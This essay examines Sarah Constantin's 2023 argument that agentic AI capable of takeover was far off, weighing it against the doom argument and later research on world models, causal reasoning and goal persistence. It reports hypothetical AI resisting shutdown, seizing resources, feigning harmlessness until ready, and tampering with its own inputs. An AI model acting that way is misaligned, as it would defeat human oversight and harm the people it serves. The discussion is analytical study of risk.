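# Sarah Constantin's "Why I Am Not an AI Doomer": the 2023 case that language models were far from agentic takeover

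## The essay and the argument it answers

The mathematician Sarah Constantin published "Why I Am Not an AI Doomer" in April 2023 on Rough Diamonds, her Substack newsletter. AI doom is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence will probably kill humanity or permanently strip it of power over its future. Constantin argued that only a machine with goals of its own could do this, and that AI research at the time was not on course to produce one. She later wrote in *Rethinking AI* that she no longer stands by the essay as written.

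Constantin studied mathematics at Princeton and took a doctorate at Yale in 2015 in applied harmonic analysis, the study of how to break signals and functions into simpler waves. She then worked in data science and machine learning at the software company Palantir, Recursion Pharmaceuticals and Starsky Robotics, and founded two organisations, one to fund research on longer lifespans and one to speed up drug discovery. Her newsletter profile, which Newsletterly's *Sarah Constantin* reproduces, adds a job at Nanotronics, a builder of AI-controlled factories, and describes her doctoral field as "old-school machine learning methods". She had applied machine learning to trucks and molecules, but neither biography mentions a post in AI safety or at a laboratory that builds language models.

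The essay came out in the spring of 2023, during a public debate about the dangers of AI. On March 14, OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest public large language model (a neural network that learns to predict text and is usually trained further to follow instructions). Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called in an open letter for AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of superhuman AI for some two decades, replied in Time magazine before the end of March that six months was far too little and that governments should shut down large training runs everywhere.

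Meanwhile, programmers were trying to turn chatbots into agents. AutoGPT, a program that became hugely popular that April, uses a language model to plan how to reach a user's high-level goal and then carry out the plan step by step. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, the Center for AI Safety judged such agents to be "still in their infancy" because they struggled with long-term planning and repeated their own mistakes. AutoGPT could be seen as a crude first version of the machine Yudkowsky feared, or as evidence that such a machine was still far away.

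### The doom argument

Those who expect doom disagree about details, but the case that Constantin was answering goes roughly like this:

1. People will build a machine that is more capable than they are at the kinds of thinking that win power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion.
2. The machine will have goals. It will pick actions because they bring about some state of the world, and it will try something else when they fail.
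3. Nobody knows how to make such a machine's goals agree with human welfare, so they probably won't.
4. Staying switched on and controlling more resources help with almost any goal. The machine will therefore have a reason to take control away from people, who might switch it off or want the resources themselves.
5. Since it is more capable than they are, it will succeed.

The fourth step makes the argument so general because it requires no malice and no particular goal. Self-protection and resources are useful for nearly any goal. The machine would also have a reason to look harmless until it is ready, which is why people who accept the argument put little trust in warning signs.

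The blogger Richard Meadows, who once held the doom view himself, set out another version of the argument in 2025 on The Deep Dish. He argues that human-level AI is plausibly months or years away, that intelligence can exceed the human level, that a human-level machine could rapidly improve itself into a superhuman one, and that there is no guaranteed way to align its goals with human survival. He calls the last claim the orthogonality thesis, which is a slightly loose use of the term. The thesis is that any level of intelligence could in principle go with any goal. If so, we can't rely on a clever enough machine to work out for itself that it ought not to kill people. Whether engineers can deliberately give a machine good goals is a separate question, and step 3 depends on a pessimistic answer to it.

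Unlike the five steps above, Meadows's first claim includes a date, which matters a good deal for what Constantin's essay can establish.

Step 2 is the least obvious of the five to a newcomer, since the computers most people know do not want anything. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses evolution to explain it. Prehistoric humans who went after a hot meal or a sharper axe did better than those who lazed around looking at the water, so natural selection left people with many desires that they doggedly pursue. A machine could pursue objectives just as doggedly without feeling determined, just as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, felt nothing about winning.

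The evolutionary half of this argument is persuasive for any training process that rewards results across a varied world, though a given method of training AI may not be one. Deep Blue supports the doom argument less well. It pursued a goal without having feelings, but the goal and every means to it were on the chessboard, and it would never have tried to win by interfering with its opponent outside the game. Constantin's essay is about the gap between pursuing a goal within such limits and pursuing one by acting in the wider world.

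### Agency without intelligence, and the reverse

Deep Blue had very little agency, which is the ability to choose actions for their expected consequences in order to reach a goal, and to keep pursuing that goal as circumstances change. Meadows defines intelligence as the ability to solve a broad range of problems, and he uses two examples to distinguish it from agency. A pocket calculator has a narrow sliver of intelligence, since it instantly solves problems that very few people could do in their heads, but it has no agency because it sits idle until somebody presses a key. An amoeba has next to no intelligence, yet it shows some agency when it compares the chemicals around it with a trace of what it sensed before and moves toward food.

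Neither is a threat to anybody. The doom argument depends on one machine having both qualities at a high level. Human-level ability across the board is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and an *agentic AGI* also has agency in the full sense. Meadows credits Constantin's essay with the idea that agency is what makes human beings so powerful and so dangerous.

The amoeba is a slightly awkward example, though, because it meets only part of the definition. It persists and adjusts, but it does not consider the consequences of its actions. Meadows can still count it as an agent because he draws on a school of biology that equates agency with life and defines both as a system's active resistance to falling apart. A language model fails that standard because its mistakes do not threaten its existence. Constantin's standard is about reasoning. In a sentence that one early reader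 quoted, Constantin writes that agency "requires reasoning about the consequences of one's actions".

So two sceptics can agree that language models lack agency but mean different things by it. A program that planned brilliantly over months toward an assigned task, without caring about its own survival, would seriously weaken Constantin's reasons for calm. It would still lack agency by Meadows's definition. Such a program might also be quite dangerous, which suggests that Constantin's notion of agency is more useful for this debate.

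### The premises

Put as a list, Constantin's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI doom requires agentic AGI.
2. Agency requires a world model, causal reasoning, and goals that survive a change of ontology.
3. AI research in 2023 was not on course to supply these.
4. So agentic AGI was probably more than ten years away.

The evidence for this reading is uneven. In a later post, Constantin summarised the essay as resting mostly on scepticism that machine-learning models were on track to acquire the "special sauce" of human intelligence, or even whatever makes an animal's intelligence good enough to keep it alive. This supports the third premise. The same post supports the first, because she still held that an AI would need something like agency to robustly protect itself or accumulate resources. The evidence for the second premise is second-hand. A link post on the forum LessWrong,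 *[Link] Sarah Constantin*, lists the three requirements, and its readers quoted some of her sentences about them. The ten-year figure is the link poster's wording, not a quotation from her.

Her first premise targets steps 2 and 4 of the doom argument. Without a machine that chooses means to ends, nothing in the scenario would try to prevent its own shutdown. The premise leaves aside the real but separate danger of catastrophes in which people supply the goals, for instance by using a capable but passive system to design a weapon.

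Some defenders of the doom view reject Constantin's first premise, arguing that the danger lies in plans, whatever produces them. They say that any plan that achieves something extremely hard in the real world will tend to include gathering resources and preventing interference, so even a system without desires would become dangerous if it wrote such a plan and somebody carried it out. This objection has some merit, but a system that could write plans that good would already have to be good at working out the consequences of actions, which is most of what Constantin meant by agency. It would lack only persistence, which a person or a simple program could provide by repeatedly asking it for the next step. The objection therefore weakens her premise less than it seems to, and shifts the dispute to what such planning requires.

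The second premise addresses that, and much of it follows from the definition. To choose an action for its consequences, a machine has to predict them, so it needs a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change. It also has to distinguish acting from observing. A falling barometer reliably comes before rain, and a machine that had learned only this correlation might try to end a drought by pushing the needle down.

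The third requirement involves a mind's ontology, the set of objects and categories in which it describes the world. People keep their goals when their ontology changes. A mother who learns that her children consist of atoms still wants to protect them. It is not obvious how a machine would do the same if its goal referred to categories it had since discarded. Constantin took this as a reason to think that we do not know how to build machines that "pursue goals coherently and persistently".

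Agency needs some of each capability, but it is harder to say how much. People have patchy world models and quite poor causal judgment, and they still dominate the planet.

If all three capabilities are necessary, Constantin needs only one of them to stay out of reach, while an opponent has to show that all three are coming. The phrase "on course" makes the third premise vulnerable, because it is a claim about what a whole field is doing, and funding can change that.

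### What Constantin granted

The essay treats AGI as possible and worth worrying about, but as requiring a different approach from the one most researchers were taking. It does not claim that AGI is impossible or that it would turn out friendly. In a line she quotes in her later post, Constantin writes that the advance to worry about would have to come from "rare maverick dreamer types" prepared to spend years in the wilderness. She also recalls having assumed that anyone with enough insight to get there would see that machine superintelligence was "a catastrophically bad idea".

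Constantin therefore accepted much of the argument she was answering, including the claim that alignment, the problem of giving a machine goals that agree with human welfare, is hard. This saddened one reader, who thought she should have disputed that claim instead of the claim that AGI is near. The reader added that someone who believed alignment to be extremely hard and AGI to be a long way off would still have every reason to be very worried and might as well accept the label of doomer.

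Some invented figures show the force of the complaint. If agentic AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2033, and a 50 percent chance of leading to catastrophe if it arrives, the risk by 2033 is 5 percent. If it has a 90 percent chance of arriving eventually, and the 50 percent stays the same, the eventual risk is 45 percent. Constantin's argument lowers only the first figure. Delay reduces the eventual risk only if people use the time to make catastrophe less likely once agentic AGI arrives.

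The essay is still relevant to the pressing question of spring 2023, which was whether to halt the training of large language models immediately. It matters a great deal to that question whether those models would lead to the dangerous kind of AI. But the argument is incomplete as an answer to doom in general, and Constantin had not really tried to complete it. She says in *Rethinking AI* that until shortly before writing it, she was sympathetic to the view that speculating about what a superintelligence would do is futile.

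Meadows, who borrows from Constantin on agency, goes much further than she did. He calls superintelligence an incoherent concept and thinks the orthogonality thesis is probably wrong because, he argues, a mind able to create new explanations would also converge on good moral ones. If he is right, such a mind would be tolerable whether it arrived early or late. Constantin made no similar argument, so her position depended on being right about the timing.

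Ten years from April 2023 is April 2033, which has not come yet. "Expected timeline" in the link post most naturally means a central estimate, so an arrival in 2030 would not by itself prove it unreasonable. The estimate is better judged by its reasons. Another early reader worried about the third premise because nobody can inspect a network's billions of numerical weights and see whether it has acquired a world model, so the field might pass the threshold without noticing. The weights are hard to read, but behaviour is easier to test, and a system that cannot predict the results of acting on the world should fail at some tasks.

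## World models, causal reasoning and insight

A machine needs a world model to act in a changing world, because it will eventually face a situation for which it has no memorised response and will have to predict the results of its possible actions. If the world never changed, it could rely on a memorised response to every situation.

The essay *Agency from a causal perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green and probably wouldn't if the grass didn't need water. A timer could turn on the sprinkler at the same hour, but it would keep doing so through a week of rain.

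To act like Mr Jones, a machine needs what Constantin called "counterfactual, causal reasoning". She doubted that it could learn this from text and pictures that people had collected.

### Wind and swaying trees

One early reader defended Constantin with a simple example. You feel wind on your face and see the trees swaying. Nobody seriously wonders whether the trees are making the wind, yet the question is surprisingly hard to settle by observation alone.

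Suppose the wind blows 20 percent of the time. The trees sway 90 percent of the time when it blows and 5 percent of the time when it doesn't, perhaps because of squirrels. They sway 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22 of the time. Wind and swaying occur together 0.18 of the time, so someone who sees the trees swaying through a window should put the probability of wind at 0.18 / 0.22, or about 0.82.

Now somebody shakes the trees. They sway just as much, but the probability of wind is still 0.2. The usual notation is P(wind | sway) ≈ 0.82 and P(wind | do(sway)) = 0.2, where "do" marks an intervention, meaning that someone set the variable by acting on it. A machine that needed wind to turn a mill, using only the first probability, would try to produce wind by shaking trees.

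Collecting more observations of the same kind would not help. In a second, imaginary world, the trees cause the wind. They sway on their own 22 percent of the time, and wind rises with probability 0.82 when they sway and 0.026 when they are still. Wind and swaying would occur together, and separately, exactly as often as in the first world. A learner could not tell the two worlds apart from these frequencies, however long it watched, but shaking a tree a dozen times and checking for wind would almost settle the question.

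A language model's training data includes written records of interventions, though, such as repair manuals, recipes and laboratory reports, so it isn't passive in quite this sense. A model trained on "we shook the tree and felt no breeze" learns from an intervention someone else made, but it can't choose an experiment to settle its own uncertainty. Constantin's claim is therefore weakest where people have already tried things and written up the results.

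Constantin kept roughly this part of the claim in her later post. She still holds that an AI can master the physical world only by interacting with it, because papers, manuals and diagrams do not contain enough for it to invent things that work on the first try. She offers to bet that no version of AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein shapes, will replace test-tube experiments.

The obvious remedy is to give the machine a body and let it act on physical objects. Constantin expected little investment in this because training in simulation had a poor record, training in the real world was expensive, and a robot that learned its job could not compete on price with an industrial robot that followed fixed instructions. Investors soon put large sums into such learning robots anyway.

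### Three objections from 2023

One reader agreed with her about robots but asked why a model couldn't learn from video games instead. A program can act in a game and observe the result millions of times at very little cost, and laboratories had already trained programs this way on multiplayer games. This is a good objection. Such a program does learn what causes what, but only inside the game, which teaches it little about chemistry. The same method works, though, wherever a computer can produce the consequences of an action, including in software. A model that changes a line of code and runs the program has intervened in a real system, so an argument based on the cost of robots doesn't rule out learning about causes this way.

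Another reader doubted that people grasp causation innately, given how hard it is to explain to someone the difference between correlation and causation. Others replied that an intuitive grasp is different from skill at explicit reasoning. A person who catches a ball has in effect solved differential equations, but may be very bad at solving them on paper. The first reader answered with the example of the baseball player Mark Teixeira, who wore mismatched socks to play because he had once done so and things had gone better.

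Both sides seem right. People judge causes well when they can act often and see the result at once, and much worse when results are slow or noisy. If that is good enough for human agency, a machine could also be an agent with quite uneven causal judgment.

The third objection, that a network might acquire a world model unnoticed, was already a little out of date in 2023 because researchers had found a way to look for world models inside networks.

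### Looking for the world inside a network

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts that listed only the moves in games of Othello, in which two players take turns placing pieces on an eight-by-eight board. They then trained a second, much smaller network to infer the position of the pieces from Othello-GPT's internal activity, and it was largely able to do so. When they altered that activity to match a different position, Othello-GPT's predicted moves changed to suit the new position.

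The network was trained only to predict the next move, yet it formed an internal representation of the board and used it to make its predictions. This is strong evidence against the idea that sequence prediction produces only associations between words. But a representation that helps predict the next move may not be useful for anything else.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by briefly training already trained networks on small, invented datasets and looking at how they extrapolated. The right answer in each dataset depended only on the state of the board, so two games that reached the same position by different moves should get the same answer. Their transformer, the type of network behind language models, ranked a legal move first 99.9 percent of the time, but on the new tasks it often gave different answers for identical boards. When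 the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the board itself, the result often had some pieces in the wrong colour but exactly the right legal moves, so the networks had recovered just enough of the board to determine the legal moves.

Even so, learning the game helped them. A transformer that had learned it could judge which colour had more pieces with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for one trained from scratch.

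In a more striking experiment, the same team simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where each planet would be next, which it did almost perfectly. They then gave it 1 percent of the true gravitational forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. Next they trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to find the formula that best fitted its output on each of five samples. They got five different formulas, one of which made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

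Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and got mostly poor results. The test was hard because they gave each model only ten of 450 force values and no hint that the values were forces. All three models are now old.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the network's failure to learn physics to the set-up of the original experiment. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the network no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. With continuous coordinates, and some noise in the training data to make it robust against its own errors, a transformer learned to fit ellipses, as Johannes Kepler did. When the researchers limited its input to the two most recent positions, its method became much closer to Newton's. They could then use a simple formula to calculate the gravitational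 force almost perfectly from its internal activity.

In this experiment, a network found the forces from passive data alone. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and they chose the two-position window because Newton's law needs only two positions. The ellipse-fitting network also predicted better over long stretches, so training a network only to predict well would not have favored finding the forces. The results still support a weaker form of Constantin's worry, that good prediction does not guarantee that a network has found the mechanism.

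### What a competent agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any sufficiently competent agent, however it was built, must have learned a world model. They define a world model as the probability that a given action, taken in a given state, leads to a given next state, which is a stricter requirement than representing the board.

Their assumptions are demanding. The world has finitely many states and at least two actions, the agent sees the whole state, some series of actions leads from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. The agent receives goals made up of as many as *n* steps, sometimes with a choice between two series of steps. On every such goal its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, so δ measures how far it falls short. Under these conditions, anyone who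 can observe the agent's choices can calculate each probability *p* in its world with an error of at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.5) on goals of up to 101 steps, the error for an event with *p* = 0.5 is at most 0.1. If it meets the same standard on goals of up to 10,001 steps, the error is at most 0.01. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model of its world if it meets this standard on long enough goals.

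The proof repeatedly offers the agent a choice between two goals, roughly that an action succeeds at most, say, 30 times in 100, or that it succeeds more often. A competent agent must choose the likelier outcome, so moving the threshold until its choice flips reveals the action's probability of success. The method uses only the agent's choices, so the agent must already have contained this knowledge.

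The theorem strongly supports Constantin's second premise, that agency requires a world model. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals extend only to the next step needs no such model, so the need comes from pursuing longer goals. But the theorem poses a problem for her third premise, because any system that already handles a wide range of long tasks must have a world model, whatever its training data and whether or not anybody can find the model in its weights. The argument about whether systems have world models then becomes an argument about how competent they are at such tasks, which is much easier to measure.

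It is uncertain how far this applies to real systems, because the real world is neither fully visible nor unchanging, and nobody has shown that a language model meets the required standard on every goal of a given length. But the result may hold even when its assumptions aren't fully met. In a made-up world of 20 states and five actions, the researchers trained agents that failed completely at some goals, and could still extract a fairly accurate model of that world from them.

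The theorem also doesn't show that an agent must know whether the wind moves the trees or the trees make the wind. An agent can plan from the probabilities of what follows each action without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. It needs that knowledge when the world changes, for instance when a gardener ties the trees to stakes and they no longer show whether the wind is blowing. An earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), proved that any agent able to cope with a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximately correct causal model. On this account, coping with a changed world takes more causal knowledge than pursuing a new goal in a familiar one.

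### Choosing what to try

Someone who understands causes should be good at choosing experiments, since an experiment is an intervention chosen for what it will reveal. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model being tested designed each experiment and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carried out the work. Each run had up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. The human baseline was the best attempt at each problem among 24 recruited experts.

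The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched that standard with less than half the computation the experts used (2.3 times their efficiency, 95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and a run cost about a thirtieth as much. The models' efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have improved much more slowly, without a similar acceleration.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that models cannot reason about interventions. However, the problems were about AI research, where a model can run many experiments, get clean answers and draw on plenty of written advice. David Owen of the research group Epoch AI still answers no in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026).

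Biology looks harder. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the evidence available at the time of 20 real decisions, drawn from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics, and had them choose the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, even though a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The benchmark comes from a company, Gamow Labs, and treats the laboratory's actual decision as the right answer, which it may not always have been. Still, the result fits the claim Constantin kept, about physical experiments, better than it fits her original doubts about causal reasoning in general.

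A machine that acts in a room or a laboratory also has to see what is in front of it. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 wrong answers that 24 models gave to questions about images. Of these, 53 percent came from misperception, 41 percent from failure to infer something unseen, and only 5 percent from faulty abstract reasoning. On 16 percent of the 2,876 questions about images in *HumanSightBench* (2026), none of the eight models first tested gave a correct answer in any of its three attempts.

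But the weakness is uneven. *FlowBench* (2026) includes questions about where things would be after a movement, a task close to what a world model is for. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94 percent of the questions about relative position, compared with 87 percent for people, though the people and the model answered different subsets of the questions. People did worst when the movement changed the answer. When it changed the answer to a question about depth, all their mistakes came from describing the scene as it was before the movement. Problems with perception may well delay machines that act in the physical world, but they are different from the lack of causal understanding that Constantin had in mind.

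### Autopilot and the moment of clarity

Constantin's essay also appealed to a familiar experience. Someone trying to fix a gadget works "on autopilot", trying every trick that has worked before. Then they stop, look closely, and realise that one part goes behind another, so the front has to come off. She thought this was "qualitatively different" from trial and error. In terms of world models, the person has started to test ideas in their head instead of trying them all by hand.

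Mathematics is a good test of whether AI can do more than apply familiar methods, because experts' usual methods have already failed on famous open problems. In 2026 AI began to solve such problems regularly.

One was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point in space to another. It says that if such a map changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, a polynomial map must undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the conjecture in three or more dimensions. To check the counterexample, one calculates a single determinant and shows that two different points land in the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that it was extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find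 it.

Blind trial and error would not have worked because there are too many maps to try. A polynomial map in three dimensions of degree five or less has 168 coefficients. Even if each can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are about 10^80 possible maps, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

That doesn't prove that the model had a moment of clarity. There is a kind of search between random trial and error and sudden insight, in which good hunches rule out nearly every option before it is tried, and a model can follow up many hunches. Human insight may work in much the same way, with most of the search happening unconsciously. Constantin's evidence that insight differs from search was mostly how the switch to insight feels, which doesn't help us judge a machine.

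A second result is harder to attribute to search of any kind. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how fast the number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart can grow as points are added to a plane. No single arrangement could refute this, because the conjecture is about what happens as the number of points increases without limit. A refutation needs a method for constructing ever larger arrangements and an argument that the method always works. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

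If insight means solving a problem after the standard methods have failed, machines now have it, at least in mathematics. This doesn't show that they have causal knowledge of the physical world, because a proof can be checked without intervening in that world.

People had also posed these problems, and models seem worse at finding worthwhile problems themselves. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what human researchers published the following year. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on the concrete approaches. Proposals scored well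 if they resembled what people actually did, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score badly.

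## Goals that persist, and the arrival of AI agents

Constantin's third requirement for an agent was a goal that survives a change of ontology, much as a mother still wants to protect her children after learning that they are made of atoms. One early reader of her essay called this an especially good point.

She gave the example of a chess engine, which generally couldn't transfer its knowledge to a new representation of the board if it had learned from only one. An engine that learned to read the board as a list of 64 numbers, one for each square, can't use a photograph of the same position, whereas a child who learned on a wooden set can play on a screen straight away.

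### Men at two resolutions

Constantin had raised the problem in a 2017 post, *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*, by asking what a machine would need in order to learn a general truth such as "all men are mortal". It would have to know which things are men. If its data are 64×64-pixel images, "men" has to be some collection of those images. If its owner then upgrades to 128×128 pixels, the machine needs a new collection that picks out the same men, and whatever it had learned about all men should still hold.

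Constantin called a cluster of similar data points a percept, such as the set of images that differ little, pixel by pixel, from a stick figure. A concept, such as "man", still applies when the raw data change. For example, a 64×64 greyscale image is a list of 4,096 numbers and a 128×128 one is a list of 16,384, so there is no pixel-by-pixel distance between them. Someone could shrink the larger image to compare them, but only because they already know that both show the same kind of thing.

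Constantin doubted that neural networks would work out concepts unaided. She thought image recognition worked partly because its designers understood images (they knew, for instance, that natural scenes are mostly smooth) and had in effect built this knowledge into the networks. In her view, nobody understood concepts that well. She had once thought she did, but had since decided that she had only been describing elaborate percepts.

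The problem is worse when the category that changes is part of a goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It starts with classical physics, in which temperature depends on how atoms move. Then it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The agent now faces what de Blanc calls an ontological crisis, in which it can't plan until it has worked out what its goal means under the new physics.

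In his formal version, the goal is a utility function *U* that assigns a number to each state in the old ontology, O₀. The agent now believes in a new ontology, O₁, with different states. It needs a map φ from O₁ to O₀, so that it can value a new state *s* by translating it back and calculating *U*(φ(*s*)). The map can send one new state to several old ones with different probabilities. De Blanc's program finds φ by adjusting it and a second map from O₀ to O₁ until each ontology can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

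De Blanc tried this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor with four places to stand, and whose goal is to be at the right-hand end. The agent can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its model is then replaced with one that has five places. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each new end with the corresponding old one, and matched the new middle place with the old second and third places with a probability of about one half each. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other place got 0, which is what most people would expect.

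This goal was easy to translate because the agent can detect when it has reached an end. If its goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the new second place and about 0.5 to the middle one. It is hard to say whether that would be a mistake, since the original goal covered only the four places the agent knew about. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies.

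He also considered avoiding the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same when its theories change. But an agent with such a goal may learn to tamper with its inputs instead of changing the world.

### Does a lost goal make a machine safe?

Constantin inferred that nobody knew how to build machines that pursue goals coherently and persistently. A machine able to take over the world would have to learn a great deal that its builders didn't know. It would probably have to revise its ontology, and nobody could tell it how to translate its goal into the new one.

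This inference has a gap, because an agent with a bad map of the corridor still walks competently, but to the wrong place. A machine whose goal shifted a little with each new theory could pursue its current goal just as persistently, and people would have even less control over what that goal was. That would make the doom argument's third step, about the difficulty of giving a machine good goals, more convincing. Constantin's argument is reassuring only if the machine breaks down when its ontology changes, and among these examples, only the chess engine one involves such a breakdown.

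A machine's builder also doesn't have to understand how the machine keeps a goal. Evolution, a process that involves no understanding, produced animals that keep goals well enough. So the second half of the argument rests on Constantin's doubt that training could produce concepts by itself, and there is more evidence on that question.

Readers in 2023 quickly objected to the chess example. One pointed out that it isn't hard to connect a chess program to a vision program and have it play from pictures. Another replied that this makes two machines, plus code a person wrote to translate between them, so neither has transferred anything. That reply is fair for the machines they had in mind, but it doesn't apply to multimodal models, which are single networks that learn from both text and images. Such a model can read a position from a photograph or a written list of moves and discuss the same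 game.

The transfer can be patchy. Researchers who trained GPT-3.5 further to play chess got much better play when they gave it the game so far as one block of text than when they split the same moves into conversation turns. Jon Kutasov and David Steinberg examined ChessGPT, a small network trained on about 16 million games in a notation that marks a check with a plus sign. According to Prince's blog post about a later attempt to repair the network, they found that it recognised check largely by the plus sign. Without the sign, it had nearly a 40 percent chance of predicting an illegal move, so its idea of check was mostly a percept in Constantin's sense.

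A larger chess network, with 270 million parameters, did better. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that it consistently chose legal moves in positions very different from those in its training data. So networks can learn something close to concepts without anyone designing those concepts, although they will use a superficial cue if the data contain one. This is strong evidence against the 2017 post.

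The chess example doesn't address the harder half of the problem, which is what an agent should do when something its goal refers to turns out not to exist. The photograph and the list of moves both contain bishops, and winning means checkmate in both. Language models do have one advantage over de Blanc's agent, because people give them goals in ordinary words. "Keep the room warm" made sense before quantum physics and still does, and a model that has learned how people use the word "warm" can follow that usage. That wouldn't help much with a discovery no human had made, since there would be no human usage to follow.

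### Agency on request

Constantin's essay was mainly about machines keeping goals, while much of the fear of doom is about machines originating them. A sailor who steers for an hour carries out the captain's goal, and one who is still heading for the same port after a month of storms has also kept it, but the captain originated it.

One early reader thought that a chatbot's lack of goals was not reassuring, because its agency might be latent. Even a model with no goals of its own would behave like an agent once somebody gave it a prompt that took agency to carry out, and the world would be in trouble unless the goal in that prompt happened to be compatible with human survival. Another reader objected that a prompt requiring agency doesn't create it, and that a model without agency would do the task badly. The first reader replied that models would already have the ability by then, and that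 ChatGPT showed early signs of it when asked to plan.

The second reader was right about the logic, but the dispute depends on what models can do, and people have a reason to make them do more. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay online by 2017, Gwern argues against the hope that AI will stay a tool, like a route planner that suggests a road but leaves the driving to someone else. Gwern points out that people want to arrive rather than get directions.

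A person who approves each step also becomes a bottleneck. If human approval takes half of a trading system's decision time, making the rest of the system infinitely fast will only double its speed. In chess played by teams of people and computers, the people at first improved the play, but from around 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

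Gwern also argues that agency makes a system better at learning. Choosing which data to study, how long to think or which experiment to run next is an action. For example, a trial that can stop as soon as its result is clear often needs only a fraction of the subjects that a fixed-size trial does. A system that makes such choices well should therefore outperform one that passively accepts whatever it gets.

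These are good reasons to expect people to want agents, but they don't address Constantin's view that the field didn't know how to build one.

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, regardless of whether it has feelings. People might say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, but they wouldn't say this of an ordinary blender. Long tasks in the real world are full of surprises, so a machine that succeeds at them must keep returning to some target. On this view, saying that the AI of 2023 was bad at long projects was more or less the same as saying that it showed few signs of wanting anything.

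Soares adds, with less argument, that a machine's target may not be the one its makers intended. For example, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people invented birth control. A machine that is very good at overcoming obstacles might treat an attempt to switch it off as another one.

The first claim is nearly true by definition, and critics thought that much of the argument's force came from switching between two meanings of "want". A model that finds good ways to get X when asked for X wants it in the behaviourist sense. If it would pursue Y just as hard when asked tomorrow, its user still controls what it wants. The fear of doom depends on people losing that control. Soares had argued elsewhere that reality is too unpredictable for anyone to get a complete plan in advance, so a planner has to keep running. The critics answered that people can keep asking it for the next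 step.

That answer seems right for a model that persists because a program repeats the request. It is less certain for a model whose training rewards success at the end of a long task, because such training could favour any persistent aim that tends to earn the reward.

### Nothing at stake

In 2025, when companies were already selling AI agents, Richard Meadows still argued on The Deep Dish that language models weren't agents at all. When your blood pressure is too high, he explained, your body relaxes the blood vessels until the pressure is back in range, rather than revising its expectations. An agent, in his view, acts on the world to keep such variables within limits, and a language model has no such variables. It can play the part of an agent, but "there is no way for it to want the thing it's pretending to want". He hoped that workarounds such as longer inputs and reinforcement learning,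 which trains a model by rewarding success, would at least produce decent "quasi-agents", but thought none of this would bring AGI any closer.

Meadows printed the best replies in *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*. One was that enough reinforcement learning will select for agency, as evolution did, because agency is useful. Meadows answered that AlphaZero, the program that taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level, could play endless games with a clear winner each time, and that almost nothing in real life is like that. Agents that could do hour-long programming tasks half the time still had trouble ordering a burrito.

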